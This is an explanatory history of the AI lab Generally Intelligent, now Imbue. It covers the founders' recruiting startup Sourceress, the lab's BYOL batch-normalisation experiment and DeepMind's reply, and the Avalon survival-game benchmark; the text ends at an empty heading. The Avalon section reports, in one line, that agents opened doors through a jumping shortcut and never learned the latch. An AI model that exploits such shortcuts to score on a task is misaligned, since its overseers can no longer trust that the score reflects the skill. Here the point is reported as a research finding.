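# How Kanjun Qiu and Josh Albrecht founded Generally Intelligent, the AI lab now called Imbue

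## The founders and Sourceress, the recruiting company they closed

Imbue is an AI company in San Francisco. Kanjun Qiu, its chief executive, and Josh Albrecht, its chief technology officer, started it as Generally Intelligent after closing a recruiting startup, Sourceress, in late 2020. Verdict's *Imbue raises $200m Series B* gives 2021 as the founding year. The founders announced the company in October 2022 and renamed it in September 2023. Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini, reports in *Firm Advises Imbue on $200 Million Series B Financing* that Imbue raised $200 million at a valuation above $1 billion when it changed its name. Imbue was then building large language models. By 2026 it was making open-source tools for people who work with AI agents, which are listed in its job advertisement *Product Engineer*.

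Self-supervised learning means training a model to predict parts or altered versions of its own data, without labels from people. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal. A seed round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. A Series A is the next, usually larger sale, and tends to happen once the product has customers. A company in stealth is operating but has not formally launched or announced its funding.

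### Two careers and a headset

Qiu studied computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did research at its Media Lab and went straight to Dropbox. She began in business operations and became chief of staff to the chief executive, Drew Houston. A company profile on We Work Remotely, *Sourceress*, credits her with growing Dropbox from 200 people to 1,200, though Masters of Scale's *The future of AI is human-centered (with Imbue's Kanjun Qiu)* puts the starting figure at 300. In a 2023 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*, she recalled an onboarding talk she used to give at Dropbox, "How to Be Effective", which she thought about a thousand people had heard.

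Albrecht began in research at the University of Pittsburgh. He tried computational neuroscience, disliked how the field approached its questions, and moved to an AI professor's group, where he published on machine translation. In a February 2021 podcast interview, which Imbue's *A new AI research lab* summarises, he explained that he enjoyed the work but doubted anyone would use the tools or read the papers, so he turned to startups. His first, BitBlinder, was a cryptocurrency-like scheme that let people use the file-sharing system BitTorrent anonymously. It attracted a lot of users but was not a very good business. His second, CloudFab, matched people who wanted objects 3D-printed with people who owned printers. It later used machine learning to predict the cost of injection-moulded parts, which led to the company's sale. Albrecht then worked at Addepar, which makes software for wealth managers.

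Qiu and Albrecht met in 2014, and Albrecht recruited Qiu away from Dropbox to start Ember, a virtual-reality hardware company. Its headset used a laser raster projector, which draws a picture by sweeping a laser beam line by line. Qiu told Latent Space that the technology was interesting but virtual reality was not what either of them cared about most. After Ember failed, they spent about three months among friends at South Park Commons, a workspace for people deciding what to do next. Ruchi Sanghvi, a former vice president of operations at Dropbox, was setting it up at the time. Sanghvi later invested in Sourceress, and South Park Commons invested in Imbue.

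Qiu said that after Ember she and Albrecht talked about doing AI research or starting a lab, at a time when several of their housemates were joining OpenAI. They lived in The Archive, a shared home near Dolores Park in San Francisco that they had started with a few friends in 2015. Its list of residents includes Tom Brown, Ben Mann and Amanda Askell, all of whom worked at OpenAI, and some of the founders' housemates co-authored the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. According to The Neighborhood, a later project by another resident, Jason Benn, the house was home to about 50 residents and subletters over five years and to the founding teams of 14 companies. Generally Intelligent drew advisers and money from the house.

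The founders chose what Qiu called the more pragmatic course, which was to apply AI to a trade and learn what it took to deploy it. According to Albrecht, they expected machine learning to automate a great deal of work and looked for work suited to it, and both had hired enough people at earlier companies to know how slow and manual hiring was.

### How Sourceress worked

Sourceress found job candidates for companies, mainly for engineering jobs. Its staff first interviewed the hiring manager, who would supervise the new employee, to learn what that manager was looking for. Albrecht gave the example of one manager who cares about credentials or years of experience and another who cares only about skills, a difference that is easy to miss in a written job description.

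The company then translated the answers into entries on a long, structured list of attributes a candidate might have, which Albrecht called an ontology. For each attribute, Sourceress had a separate machine-learning model to predict whether a given person had it. The system combined these models to search for everyone with the attributes the manager wanted. The advantage of this design is that a model for one kind of experience can be reused for every customer who asks for it, so a new job needs a new combination of models and only occasionally a new model.

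Sourceress then emailed the candidates. People did much of this work, because language models of the time could not write a convincing personal email. The company employed a team of writers to customise the messages, and software automated a good part of the customisation. Sourceress also handled scheduling. The hiring manager saw interested candidates arriving in the inbox, which Qiu described as "pretty magical".

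The company called this a "human-assisted AI platform", which seems fair. Its best-known performance claim, repeated in Y Combinator's directory entry *Sourceress*, is that hiring managers were excited about the candidates more than 85% of the time. The figure comes from the company's marketing and measures managers' first reactions, not how many candidates took the job or stayed in it.

In 2023, Qiu was more reserved about the product than the company had been in its marketing. Managers had to believe that someone, or something, had vetted each candidate properly and picked that person for a reason. She said the founders had learned a lot at Sourceress about what it takes to make a product that people can trust and rely on, but added, "I think we never really fully got there." She traced Imbue's later interest in making agents trustworthy to this experience.

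### The money

Sourceress went through Y Combinator in the summer of 2017, a programme that invests a little in each startup in a batch and coaches them for about three months. Wellfound's *Sourceress*, a recruitment profile from when the team had ten people, includes the company's claim that its revenue grew tenfold in those three months. Such fast growth usually means that revenue started very small, and the profile gives neither the starting nor the final figure.

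Sourceress then raised a $3.5 million seed round. FinSMEs' *Sourceress Raises $3.5m in Funding* (2017) lists the backers as Lightspeed Venture Partners, Y Combinator, a group of OpenAI researchers, and Dropbox's two founders, Houston and Arash Ferdowsi. Wellfound's *Sourceress Funding Rounds, Valuation & Investors* adds Endure Capital and Basis Set Ventures, a fund that specialises in AI. The company claimed that its valuation was among the highest ever for a startup leaving Y Combinator.

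Much of this support came from people who already knew the founders. FinSMEs named two customers, Dropbox and Addepar, both former employers of Qiu and Albrecht. Christina Kim, one of the company's five leaders listed in the same report, lived at The Archive. Such connections are common for young startups, but they made the early customers and investors weaker evidence of demand than strangers would have been.

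Sourceress's sales reached the millions of dollars, according to a 2023 Forbes article that gives the fullest account of how the company ended. The team grew to 35 people, according to Y Combinator. The total the company raised is less clear. Wellfound lists a single round of $3.5 million, but Qiu has spoken of "our Series A" at Sourceress, so the company must have raised more. The later money most likely came from DFJ, a venture firm that Masters of Scale names as a backer but that does not appear in reports of the seed round. Threshold Ventures, which invested in both Sourceress and Generally Intelligent, was founded by a team from DFJ's venture business.

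One of the Latent Space hosts put the company's total funding at $30 million in a question to Qiu, who answered the rest of the question without commenting on the figure. It is probably wrong, because it would require a Series A of more than $26 million, over seven times the seed round, and none of the company's profiles mentions a round that large.

### Why growth stalled

Qiu's explanation is churn, the share of its customers or revenue that a business loses each year. Every subscription business has some, but she argued that in recruiting the product itself causes it, because a company signs up to fill a job and stops paying once Sourceress fills it. She accepted the host's comparison with dating services, which lose their customers when they succeed.

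She illustrated the effect with a business that loses 30% of its revenue every year. The percentage was an example, and she did not present it as Sourceress's actual rate. Suppose such a business also wins $3 million of new sales every year, starting from nothing. Each year's revenue is 70% of the previous year's plus $3 million:

| Year | Kept from the year before | New sales | Revenue | Growth |
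|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $3.0m | $3.0m | – |
| 2 | $2.1m | $3.0m | $5.1m | 70% |
| 3 | $3.6m | $3.0m | $6.6m | 29% |
| 4 | $4.6m | $3.0m | $7.6m | 16% |
| 5 | $5.3m | $3.0m | $8.3m | 9% |
| 10 | $6.7m | $3.0m | $9.7m | 1% |

Revenue approaches $10 million but never passes it. At that level, the company loses 30%, or $3 million, a year, so the sales team spends all its effort replacing customers who have left. In general, the ceiling equals yearly new sales divided by the churn rate. At 10% churn, the same sales team could build a $30 million business.

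The ceiling rises if the company sells more each year, so churn alone does not prevent growth, but the company has to sell more to grow by the same amount. To double from $10 million to $20 million in one year, the business in the example would have to sell $13 million of new work, compared with $10 million if it had no churn, and it would then lose $6 million the following year. The problem should be milder with large customers, because a firm that is adding hundreds of people, as Dropbox once was, has more vacancies to fill after the first. Qiu did not say how Sourceress's revenue was divided between such firms and small ones that hired one person and left.

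Even so, Qiu called it "actually a pretty good business". A company with steady revenue of $10 million can pay its staff and perhaps its owners, but venture investors need a few very large successes to cover their losses, because most of their investments fail. Qiu said that she and Albrecht noticed the churn problem fairly soon after the Series A, when they had just taken more money on the expectation of rapid growth.

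Albrecht gave his reasons in that February 2021 interview, months after the closure. He said Sourceress worked really well but could not become as big as they wanted, and that they had found many poorly aligned incentives in the recruiting industry. The churn Qiu described would limit the company's growth in this way. Albrecht's complaint about incentives is broader, but losing satisfied customers is one example, because a recruiter on subscription earns more from a search that drags on than from one that ends in a week.

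Josh Stein of Threshold, speaking as an investor, was the bluntest, telling Forbes that Sourceress had not been a breakout success. The cause could have been high churn, but it could equally have been that too few companies wanted the product in the first place. Both founders say the product worked well, but they had an obvious interest in saying so because they were presenting themselves as the leaders of a new company. Stein had backed that company too. Retention figures would help settle the matter, but the founders have given only the hypothetical 30%. Churn is still the most convincing explanation, because it follows from how recruiting works and does not depend on anyone's memory.

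Qiu and Albrecht had wanted to do AI research after Ember, and Albrecht said they had been considering a move to it ever since the seed round. Bryden Fogelman was an engineer who had joined Sourceress from Tesla to work on the product. In Imbue's *Bryden Fogelman* (2023), he recalls telling Albrecht that he would rather do machine learning, and Albrecht replying, "Great, that's all we're going to do now!" Fogelman became one of the first members of the research team.

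### The closure

Sourceress closed in late 2020. Forbes reported that the founders returned about $4 million to investors and offered them a stake in whatever they did next. That was more than the entire seed round, so Qiu and Albrecht could presumably have kept the company going for some time with a smaller team.

When a startup shuts down, its investors ordinarily take a share of any remaining cash and write off the rest. Sourceress's backers were also offered a rollover, meaning a stake in the same founders' new venture, which had no product or settled plan yet. At least one backer seems to have accepted. Basis Set's *Imbue* portfolio page lists the company as a pre-seed investment made in 2017, the year the fund backed Sourceress and some four years before the research company existed. The simplest reading is that Basis Set's original stake carried over. The terms of the exchange, and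 how many other investors accepted it, are not public.

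## From recruiting to a research lab, 2019 to 2021

The research began before Sourceress closed. LinkedIn lists 2021 as Generally Intelligent's starting date, but Qiu told Latent Space in 2023 that she and Albrecht had been thinking very seriously about it since late 2019 or early 2020, though in the recording she said that in late 2019 it was "not exactly this idea".

### When the company began

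By August 2020 a team was doing research, presumably on Sourceress's payroll. That month Albrecht and Abe Fetterman, a plasma physicist, published *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)*, a post about their attempt to reproduce a new DeepMind method for training image models without labels. They thanked seven "team members" by name. The project had no name yet, and they kept the code in an online account called "untitled-ai".

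The lab had a name by December 2020. *Generally Intelligent #0* (Albrecht and Qiu, 2020) announced a podcast for deep-learning researchers on 6 December. The title echoes "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the field's term for AI that can do most of what people can do, but the founders said they chose it to remind themselves that everyone makes mistakes and that researchers should celebrate theirs. Ten days later they also used the name for the lab, opening their first interview, *Kelvin Guu, Google AI* (Albrecht and Qiu, 2020), with the words "We run Generally Intelligent, an independent research lab".

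Charlie You interviewed Albrecht for the Machine Learning Engineered podcast in February 2021 and called the lab a pivot from Sourceress in *Starting an Independent AI Research Lab with Josh Albrecht from Generally Intelligent* (2021). The company's own page about that interview now describes a pivot "to Imbue", a name it did not adopt until September 2023. Someone evidently replaced the name in the old posts, so they are poor evidence of what anyone called the lab at the time. Charlie You's page and the podcast's spoken introduction are better evidence.

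It is harder to establish whether Generally Intelligent was legally the same company as Sourceress. Y Combinator still lists Sourceress as active, at a web address ending in "generally-intelligent", which suggests that it treated the lab as a continuation of Sourceress. An undated profile of Imbue on the jobs site Hired lists Y Combinator, OpenAI researchers and Lightspeed as backers, all of whom had backed Sourceress. A startup that changes direction often keeps the same corporation and legally changes its name, so its investors keep their shares.

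Forbes's account of the closure, however, suggests that Generally Intelligent was a separate corporation from Sourceress. The founders would hardly have needed to offer investors a stake in their next venture if the investors already owned part of it. TrademarkDir's *IMBUE Trademark*, a copy of an application from August 2023, lists Generally Intelligent, Inc. and Imbue, Inc. as owners and does not mention Sourceress, Inc. According to the investor database Zonebourse, Qiu held her posts at Sourceress, Inc. until April 2021. Such databases are often wrong about private companies, but if this one is right, the corporation continued to exist for several months after its business closed. A certificate of name change or dissolution would settle the question.

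Business directories also differ on the founding year. Koala's *Generally Intelligent* gives 2020 and South Park Commons' *Generally Intelligent* gives 2021. The better answer for the lab is 2020, because it had a team and published research by August of that year and a name by December. The 2021 date may be correct for the company as a legal entity.

### Why the founders changed their minds

Qiu and Albrecht had talked about starting an AI lab several years earlier, after Ember failed. Qiu recalled in the Forbes profile that it had felt "a little too crazy" to walk away from what they had built. Albrecht gave more practical reasons in an interview with You. According to Imbue's notes on the interview, they had held back because they were unsure how a lab could be a business and how they could make meaningful progress.

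By early 2020 the founders thought they could see a route to progress. Qiu's explanation to Latent Space amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. Language models were getting better with scale, meaning more data, more computing power and larger models. Two of the founders' housemates, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, were the first two authors of the GPT-3 paper. Early versions did not seem very useful, Qiu said, but she and Albrecht could see how people would improve them.
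2. Self-supervised learning already worked on text, and it had begun to work on images. MoCo came out in 2019 and SimCLR in early 2020. Both methods train a model to recognise when two altered copies of a picture come from the same original.
3. People learn largely without labels. They look things up and try to figure them out.
4. Machines might therefore be able to learn as people do, in which case computers could do far more than they do now.

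The claim about images is the best supported by sources from the time. The August 2020 post cites successes in language, images and audio, and adds that some people believed self-supervised learning might be an important part of human-like intelligence. Qiu made her remarks about scale in 2023, after ChatGPT had made language models famous, so hindsight may have made them more definite. The founders did follow the subject closely, and asked their first podcast guest about GPT-3 at length, but the lab's early projects concerned images and simulated worlds.

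The conclusion goes further than the evidence. MoCo and SimCLR showed that a model could learn from unlabelled photographs to tell pictures apart, but a child also moves around, handles things and gets corrected by adults. Albrecht also pointed out to You that the standard image collections contain no pictures of blank walls, because nobody photographs them, whereas most of what a person sees in a day is boring. So even without labels, people have chosen what the model learns from.

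Qiu said that she and Albrecht first looked for a startup idea that would use self-supervised learning, and did not realise they "could actually just build a research lab". This is a little odd, given the conversations after Ember. The founders never answered the question of how a lab could be a business as clearly as the question of progress. Albrecht thought the returns to more general AI would be so large that it suited venture investors. That explains how a lab might raise money without a product, but not how it would earn any. Sourceress's growth had also slowed, so the founders had less to lose by leaving it.

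### Albrecht's plan in February 2021

According to Imbue's notes on the interview, Albrecht considered a system more general if it could take on more kinds of work without an engineer adjusting it for each new job. He meant tasks that matter to people and to the economy. Sourceress was far from general by this definition, because it used a separate model for every attribute of a candidate.

He also told You that "machine learning is not really about automation". He thought it was much more about helping people with the work they were already doing, and that developers should judge it by how well it served human values. He had changed his mind, since he and Qiu had gone into recruiting while looking for work to automate. Qiu made a related argument to Latent Space in 2023. She said that if she had been born in 1900, she would have spent most of her time carrying water, fetching wood for the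 stove and scrubbing dishes. Cheap energy had freed people from that labour, and she expected AI to free them from chores such as paying bills and planning travel.

In Qiu's version, though, AI helps people by automating the work they would rather not do. The contrast between helping people and automating their work therefore depends on who decides which tasks to hand over. A worker who gives AI the dull part of a job is in a very different position from one whose employer gives it the whole job. Imbue's notes include nothing from Albrecht on how the lab would favour the first outcome.

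Albrecht wanted to train agents in simulated worlds. Someone who builds a simulator can start with a very simple scene and add detail until the method stops working. With ordinary photographs or video, a researcher has much less control and often cannot tell which feature of the scene caused a failure.

The first problems on his list were problems that infants solve early. One was object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is hidden. If a ball rolls behind a box, a model predicting the next few seconds of video will do badly unless it keeps track of the hidden ball. The video shows the right answer when the ball comes out, so nobody has to label anything. Another was gravity, which a model could learn similarly, by predicting how things fall. South Park Commons' profile quotes the company describing the same plan, which was to start with simple self-supervised models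 and work through "human developmental milestones of increasing complexity".

Albrecht's view of animals helps explain this order. He thought that intelligence was "99% there in the monkey brain", and that language and symbolic reasoning were a late addition. If so, a lab should start with sight and movement. He borrowed an analogy from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, in which unsupervised learning (here, much the same as self-supervised learning) is the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry on top. Albrecht had once doubted neural networks altogether, but changed his mind as it became clearer that they could generalise to cases outside their training data.

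A simulator contains only the physics its programmers put in, so an agent that learns to handle gravity there may still fail in a real kitchen. Albrecht was interested in several remedies, including domain randomisation, in which researchers randomly vary how the simulated world looks and behaves so that the agent cannot depend on its quirks. Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, discussed roboticists' old joke that simulation is "doomed to succeed" on the company's podcast in 2023.

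Albrecht's brief case for safety was that a good future was much more likely if people built intelligences "that are similar to us" and actually understood them. Understanding would help, because engineers who know why a system behaves a certain way can predict some of its failures. But the lab was studying how models learn, and researchers can know a lot about that without knowing what a particular trained model will do. Similarity to people is less reassuring, since people lie to each other and compete for power.

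You's page marks three and a half minutes of the interview as a discussion of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Imbue's notes have no entry for it, though they are more detailed elsewhere. The page also links to *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a 2020 paper in which Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use a mathematical model to show that a system pursuing an incomplete measure of what people value can eventually leave them worse off. This problem comes from the system's goal, so it would remain even if the lab understood exactly how the system had learned.

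### The forecast

In February 2021, Albrecht gave a 60–70% chance that AGI was 10 to 20 years away. He defined AGI as the point at which machines could do 90% of the economically valuable tasks people did in 2021, each for less than a million dollars of engineering.

This definition is about cost. It covers only tasks that people did in 2021, so new kinds of work do not count, and it depends on whether machines could do the work, not on whether anyone uses them for it. It does not require a single system that does everything. The million dollars presumably applies to each task, since it would be a tiny budget for the whole economy. An employer would recover that sum almost at once on a job that thousands of people do, but would need ten years on one that costs $100,000 a year. AGI in Albrecht's sense could therefore arrive well before most small jobs were worth the money to automate.

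### The team and how it worked

The August 2020 post identifies nine people, counting its two authors. Eleven people wrote the 2022 paper on Avalon, the simulated world that the company released at its launch. Five names appear in both places:

| 2020 and 2022 | 2020 only | 2022 only |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Albrecht | Jason Benn | Ellie Kitanidis |
| Abe Fetterman | Hristijan Bogoevski | Maksis Knutins |
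| Bryden Fogelman | Timothy Devries | Zachary Polizzi |
| Kanjun Qiu | Ali Rohde | Michael Rosenthal |
| Bartosz Wróblewski | | Nicole Seo |
| | | James Simon |

The four people whose names are missing may still have worked at the company, since a paper's author list doesn't necessarily include all staff. Simon was a doctoral student at Berkeley and a research fellow at the company, and used methods from theoretical physics to study how neural networks learn.

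"Our team built our last company together," according to the Hired profile of Imbue. This is true of the founders and Fogelman, and probably of others, because the team was already working before Sourceress closed. The founders' friends also helped. Albrecht and Fetterman thanked Brown, Mann and Christina Kim, a former Sourceress leader, for comments on the 2020 post.

Albrecht told You that the lab had an advantage over universities because its researchers didn't have to publish constantly. They could ask new questions instead of chasing the best score on existing ones, and he wanted them to pursue their own ideas, however crazy or contrarian. The team held a daily meeting called the "hot tub", in which everyone asked one person about their recent work. In a group of nine, each person's turn would come about once every two weeks. The team also tried to measure how quickly it was removing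 obstacles.

One of its tools, "Auto Abe", searched for good hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training begins, such as how much the model changes after each error. Poor settings can make a good idea look like a failure, and finding better ones by hand means training the model many times. The name presumably refers to Fetterman. Qiu told Latent Space that a later tool, CARBS, came from Fetterman's attempt to automate his own tuning and borrowed ideas from plasma physics. Auto Abe was probably an early version of CARBS.

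### How secret the "stealth" period was

Generally Intelligent did not hide its existence or its research between 2020 and its launch in October 2022. It published its experiments with the code. In an interview with You that lasted nearly an hour and a half, Albrecht described the lab's plans and said it wanted to be very open about everything it did. He also said it was starting to hire and to work with researchers elsewhere.

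The podcast was the most visible part of this. Albrecht and Qiu wanted to use it to share the hunches and failed experiments that researchers usually discuss only with friends. Qiu's *Generally Intelligent* page lists 20 numbered episodes by mid-October 2022, 16 of them from the first year or so. In the tenth, Hadfield-Menell discussed the problem of giving AI the right goals, and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley discussed machine-learning safety in June 2021. The podcast kept its name when the company became Imbue, and it now also covers the social and political effects of AI.

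Few people outside the field would have come across any of this. The founders wrote in the podcast's announcement that a large general audience was "an explicit non-goal", and they assumed that listeners already knew the subject. The company was therefore in "stealth" only in the narrow sense that startups use. Latent Space's hosts still used the word, in quotation marks, in 2023, but by then they meant that the company had not released any models for people to try.

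## Research before the launch: the BYOL experiment and Avalon

The team published its first experiment in August 2020, and DeepMind replied to it within about two months. The experiment dealt with a puzzle in self-supervised learning, the approach that had persuaded the founders to start a lab. DeepMind's new method for images, Bootstrap Your Own Latent (BYOL), worked very well, but it was not obvious why it worked at all.

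### How BYOL works

The best earlier methods, SimCLR and MoCo, used contrastive learning. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation. Training makes the lists for two crops of the same photograph more alike, and less like the lists for other photographs. Without those other photographs, the network could get a perfect score by giving every picture the same list. This failure, called collapse, makes the network useless because its output does not depend on the picture.

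Comparing pictures is costly, since SimCLR needs very large batches of them and MoCo has to store its past outputs. In 2020 Grill, Strub and colleagues, in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, set out to do without the comparisons. They started from an odd finding about ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A simple classifier working from the outputs of a random, untrained network got 1.4% of the pictures right. When they trained a second network merely to predict the random network's outputs, the second one reached 18.8%. BYOL repeats this trick continuously:

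1. The program makes two altered versions of a picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours.
2. An "online" network processes one version, and an extra part called the predictor guesses what a "target" network will output for the other.
3. Training adjusts the online network to improve the guess but does not adjust the target network to match.
4. The target network then drifts towards the online one. With a typical setting, each of its weights becomes 99% of its old value plus 1% of the online network's.

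The training score depends only on how well the guess matches the target, so two networks that always output the same list would get a perfect score. In practice, BYOL did not collapse into this behavior. It reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR and 71.1% for the second version of MoCo, with networks of the same size.

### The missing batch normalisation

Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht found their explanation by accident. They had adapted their BYOL program from code for MoCo, and the network did no better than a random one. When they compared their program with someone else's version, they saw that they had left batch normalisation out of the projector and the predictor, the two small networks that follow the main image network (the encoder).

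Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network. For each number, it takes the values for all the pictures in the current batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose a network has nearly collapsed and gives three pictures almost the same value:

| Picture | Value | Minus the average (5.1) | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5.0 | −0.1 | −1.22 |
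| Cat | 5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 5.2 | +0.1 | +1.22 |

The three values are now far apart, and each depends on the others. If the car's value had been 5.8, the dog's would have been −0.84, even though nothing about the dog had changed.

Fetterman and Albrecht trained a small standard network, ResNet-18, on STL-10, a collection of mostly unlabelled pictures, for ten passes through the data. They then tested how well a simple classifier could sort pictures into ten categories from the network's outputs. Their post, which Imbue still hosts, gives these results:

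| Normalisation in the projector and predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation in both | 57.7% |
| Batch normalisation in the projector only | 55.3% |
| Batch normalisation in the predictor only | 48.0% |
| None | 28.3% |
| Layer normalisation in both | 29.4% |
| None, but with contrastive training | 44.1% |
| Random network, no training | 28.8% |

They also measured how similar the outputs were, on a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. With batch normalisation, two versions of the same picture scored 0.88 and two different pictures scored 0.27. Without it, both scores were 0.9999, so the network had collapsed.

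Layer normalisation also rescales, but it uses only the numbers from one picture. Its failure convinced Fetterman and Albrecht that the other pictures in the batch were essential. They inferred that batch normalisation was a hidden form of contrastive learning that compared each picture with the average of its batch instead of with other pictures one by one.

This was a reasonable reading of the results, but batch normalisation also keeps the numbers in each layer at a workable scale from the start of training, whatever the network's initial weights. The experiment could not separate that effect from the effect of comparing pictures.

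### DeepMind's reply

In October 2020, Richemond, Grill and colleagues confirmed in *BYOL works even without batch statistics* that BYOL fails without batch normalisation. When they removed all of it, accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1%, no better than guessing. But they attributed the failure to bad scaling at the start of training. This affects BYOL twice, because the online network learns from the outputs of a target network that is also badly scaled.

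To test this, they ran one batch of pictures through the network before training and recorded the average and spread at each layer. They used these figures to set better starting scales, then trained the network without batch normalisation. No picture could affect another's output during training, yet the network reached 65.7%.

That still left a gap of almost nine points, which the hidden comparison might have explained. So they combined group normalisation, which rescales numbers within a single picture, with weight standardisation, which rescales the network's weights. Neither method compares pictures, yet accuracy rose to 73.9%, against 74.3% for the original.

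Fetterman and Albrecht were right that removing batch normalisation from the standard method breaks it. But their explanation was wrong, at least as an account of what BYOL needs. Batch normalisation does link the pictures in a batch, as the example with the dog shows, but BYOL can do almost as well without that link.

They had already conceded part of this in their post. The BYOL team had told them that their set-up differed from the original, so they ran more tests before publishing. The results are in Imbue's *Appendix for "Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with 'Bootstrap Your Own Latent'"*. With DeepMind's optimiser, LARS, which adjusts the size of the training steps separately for each layer, a network without batch normalisation recovered from collapse. When they halved the learning rate, it collapsed and did not recover. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a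 network's weights, also let it escape after about 100 passes, and it eventually reached 56%. A network with group normalisation and weight standardisation reached 51%.

Fetterman and Albrecht regarded all of these as fragile substitutes for batch normalisation. But DeepMind later reached 73.9% with one of them, group normalisation with weight standardisation. The two scores come from different networks and images, so they are not directly comparable, but DeepMind also used LARS, tuned the settings and trained for 1,000 passes. The team had tested a counterexample to its own theory and mistook a poorly tuned result for a limit of the method. The post nevertheless recommended this combination to anyone who wanted to avoid the side effects of batch normalisation, and that advice has held up better than the theory.

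The 28.3% result in the main experiment also depended on the set-up, because the encoder still used batch normalisation. Richemond and colleagues got 72.1% with a similar set-up and suggested that the choice of optimiser might explain the difference. Fetterman and Albrecht had found that their network began to recover when trained for longer.

### What prevents collapse

Later work showed that batch normalisation is not sufficient either, so the post was wrong to claim that it "makes mode collapse impossible". In November 2020, Chen and He's *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* described SimSiam, a simpler relative of BYOL that has no slow-moving target network and scored 67.7% on ImageNet. When Chen and He let training adjust both sides of the comparison, instead of holding one side fixed as the target, accuracy fell to 0.1% with batch normalisation still in place.

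Researchers then turned to the predictor. Tian and colleagues, in *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021), analysed a network simple enough to solve with algebra. In a one-number simplification of their argument, the network multiplies each picture by a weight *w*, and noise makes up a fifth of the variation in each altered version. The best guess at one altered version is therefore 0.8 times the other. Without a predictor, training settles where *w* = 0.8*w*, which is true only if *w* is zero, meaning the network has collapsed. With a predictor that multiplies by 0.8, the condition becomes 0.8*w* = 0.8*w*, so *w* no longer has to be zero.

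Experiments in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) support the idea that the two sides must differ, since SimSiam collapsed when both had a predictor. Part of the contrastive intuition also holds. In measurements from *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), SimSiam spreads its representations apart during training, although nothing in its training score rewards this. In late 2022, *Link Prediction with Non-Contrastive Learning* still described the absence of collapse as not fully understood.

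Getting DeepMind to run new experiments in response was a good start for such a small team. Richemond and colleagues thanked the post's authors for discussions. They cited the post at an "untitled-ai" web address, but there is no good evidence that "untitled-ai" was the lab's working name. Imbue's copy of the post, last updated in April 2026, still has the original conclusion and no note about DeepMind's reply.

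### Avalon: twenty tasks with one reward

The lab's largest project before the launch was Avalon, a simulated world it built for reinforcement learning. Kanjun Qiu told Latent Space that researchers in the field had complained of a lack of good tests for abilities such as planning and curiosity. Existing tests also tended to have a reward designed by hand for each task. Generally Intelligent released Avalon on the day the lab launched in October 2022.

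Avalon is a survival game set on islands full of fruit trees, animals and cliffs. In *Avalon*, Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) gave all 20 tasks the same reward, the change in the agent's energy. Eating adds energy, while predators and long falls reduce it. During training, the agent also receives a tiny penalty for moving and for each frame that passes. The tasks differ only in their generated worlds.

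In the "climb" task, for example, the agent can reach the food only by climbing a cliff. It has to reach up with one hand, grip the rock, pull down and repeat with the other hand, without letting go. At higher difficulties the cliff is taller and the climbable path is narrower and bends. Eating an apple gives the agent 1 unit of energy and each frame uses 0.0001, so an agent that eats the apple after 1,000 frames scores about 0.9. An agent that climbs nine-tenths of the way and gives up scores about −0.1, roughly the same as one that stood still.

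Avalon's "jump" task replaces the cliff in the climbing task with a chasm and changes nothing else, so what an agent learns in one task is more likely to help in another. Rewarding an agent for every metre of height could make climbing easier to learn, but that reward would be useless for crossing a chasm.

Sixteen tasks are basic and mostly test one skill, such as eating, throwing, stacking stones or opening doors. The other four, called navigate, find, gather and survive, combine several. The program can make a combined task by putting a ring of cliffs inside a ring-shaped chasm, so that the agent has to jump and then climb.

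Avalon runs at about 7,000 steps a second, while two research environments based on Minecraft ran at fewer than 50. Simulating the 50 million steps of a standard training run therefore takes about two hours in Avalon and more than eleven days in the Minecraft environments. The agent's controls correspond to a virtual-reality headset and two hand controllers, so people can play the same game. Thirty-two people played for about 215 hours across 1,000 test worlds and got at least some food in 84% of their attempts.

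### How the agents did

Albrecht and colleagues tested three well-known algorithms. PPO and IMPALA learn which actions pay off, and DreamerV2 also learns a model of the world and practises inside it. All of them trained on the basic tasks only, so the combined tasks were new to them. In the table, 100 is the average human score and 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random:

| Tasks | PPO | DreamerV2 | IMPALA | IMPALA, ten times longer | IMPALA, no curriculum |
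|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 70.8 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 0.1 |
| Climb | 19.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 33.2 | 0 |
| Throw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 16 basic | 20.2 | 24.4 | 24.7 | 27.4 | 0 |
| All 4 combined | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 0 |
| All 20 | 16.5 | 19.9 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 0 |

Even some of the successes were less impressive than they looked. Agents opened doors by grabbing the latch and jumping, which worked reliably and didn't require them to learn how a latch works.

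The shared reward did help with some tasks. An IMPALA agent that trained only on climbing scored 0, but one that divided the same number of steps among all 16 basic tasks scored 22.9 on climbing. Presumably it learned to grip and eat in easier worlds, then occasionally got up a cliff and discovered the food at the top. On "hunt", though, the agent that trained on all 16 tasks scored 7.1, while one that trained only on that task scored 25.0.

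### Qiu's two lessons

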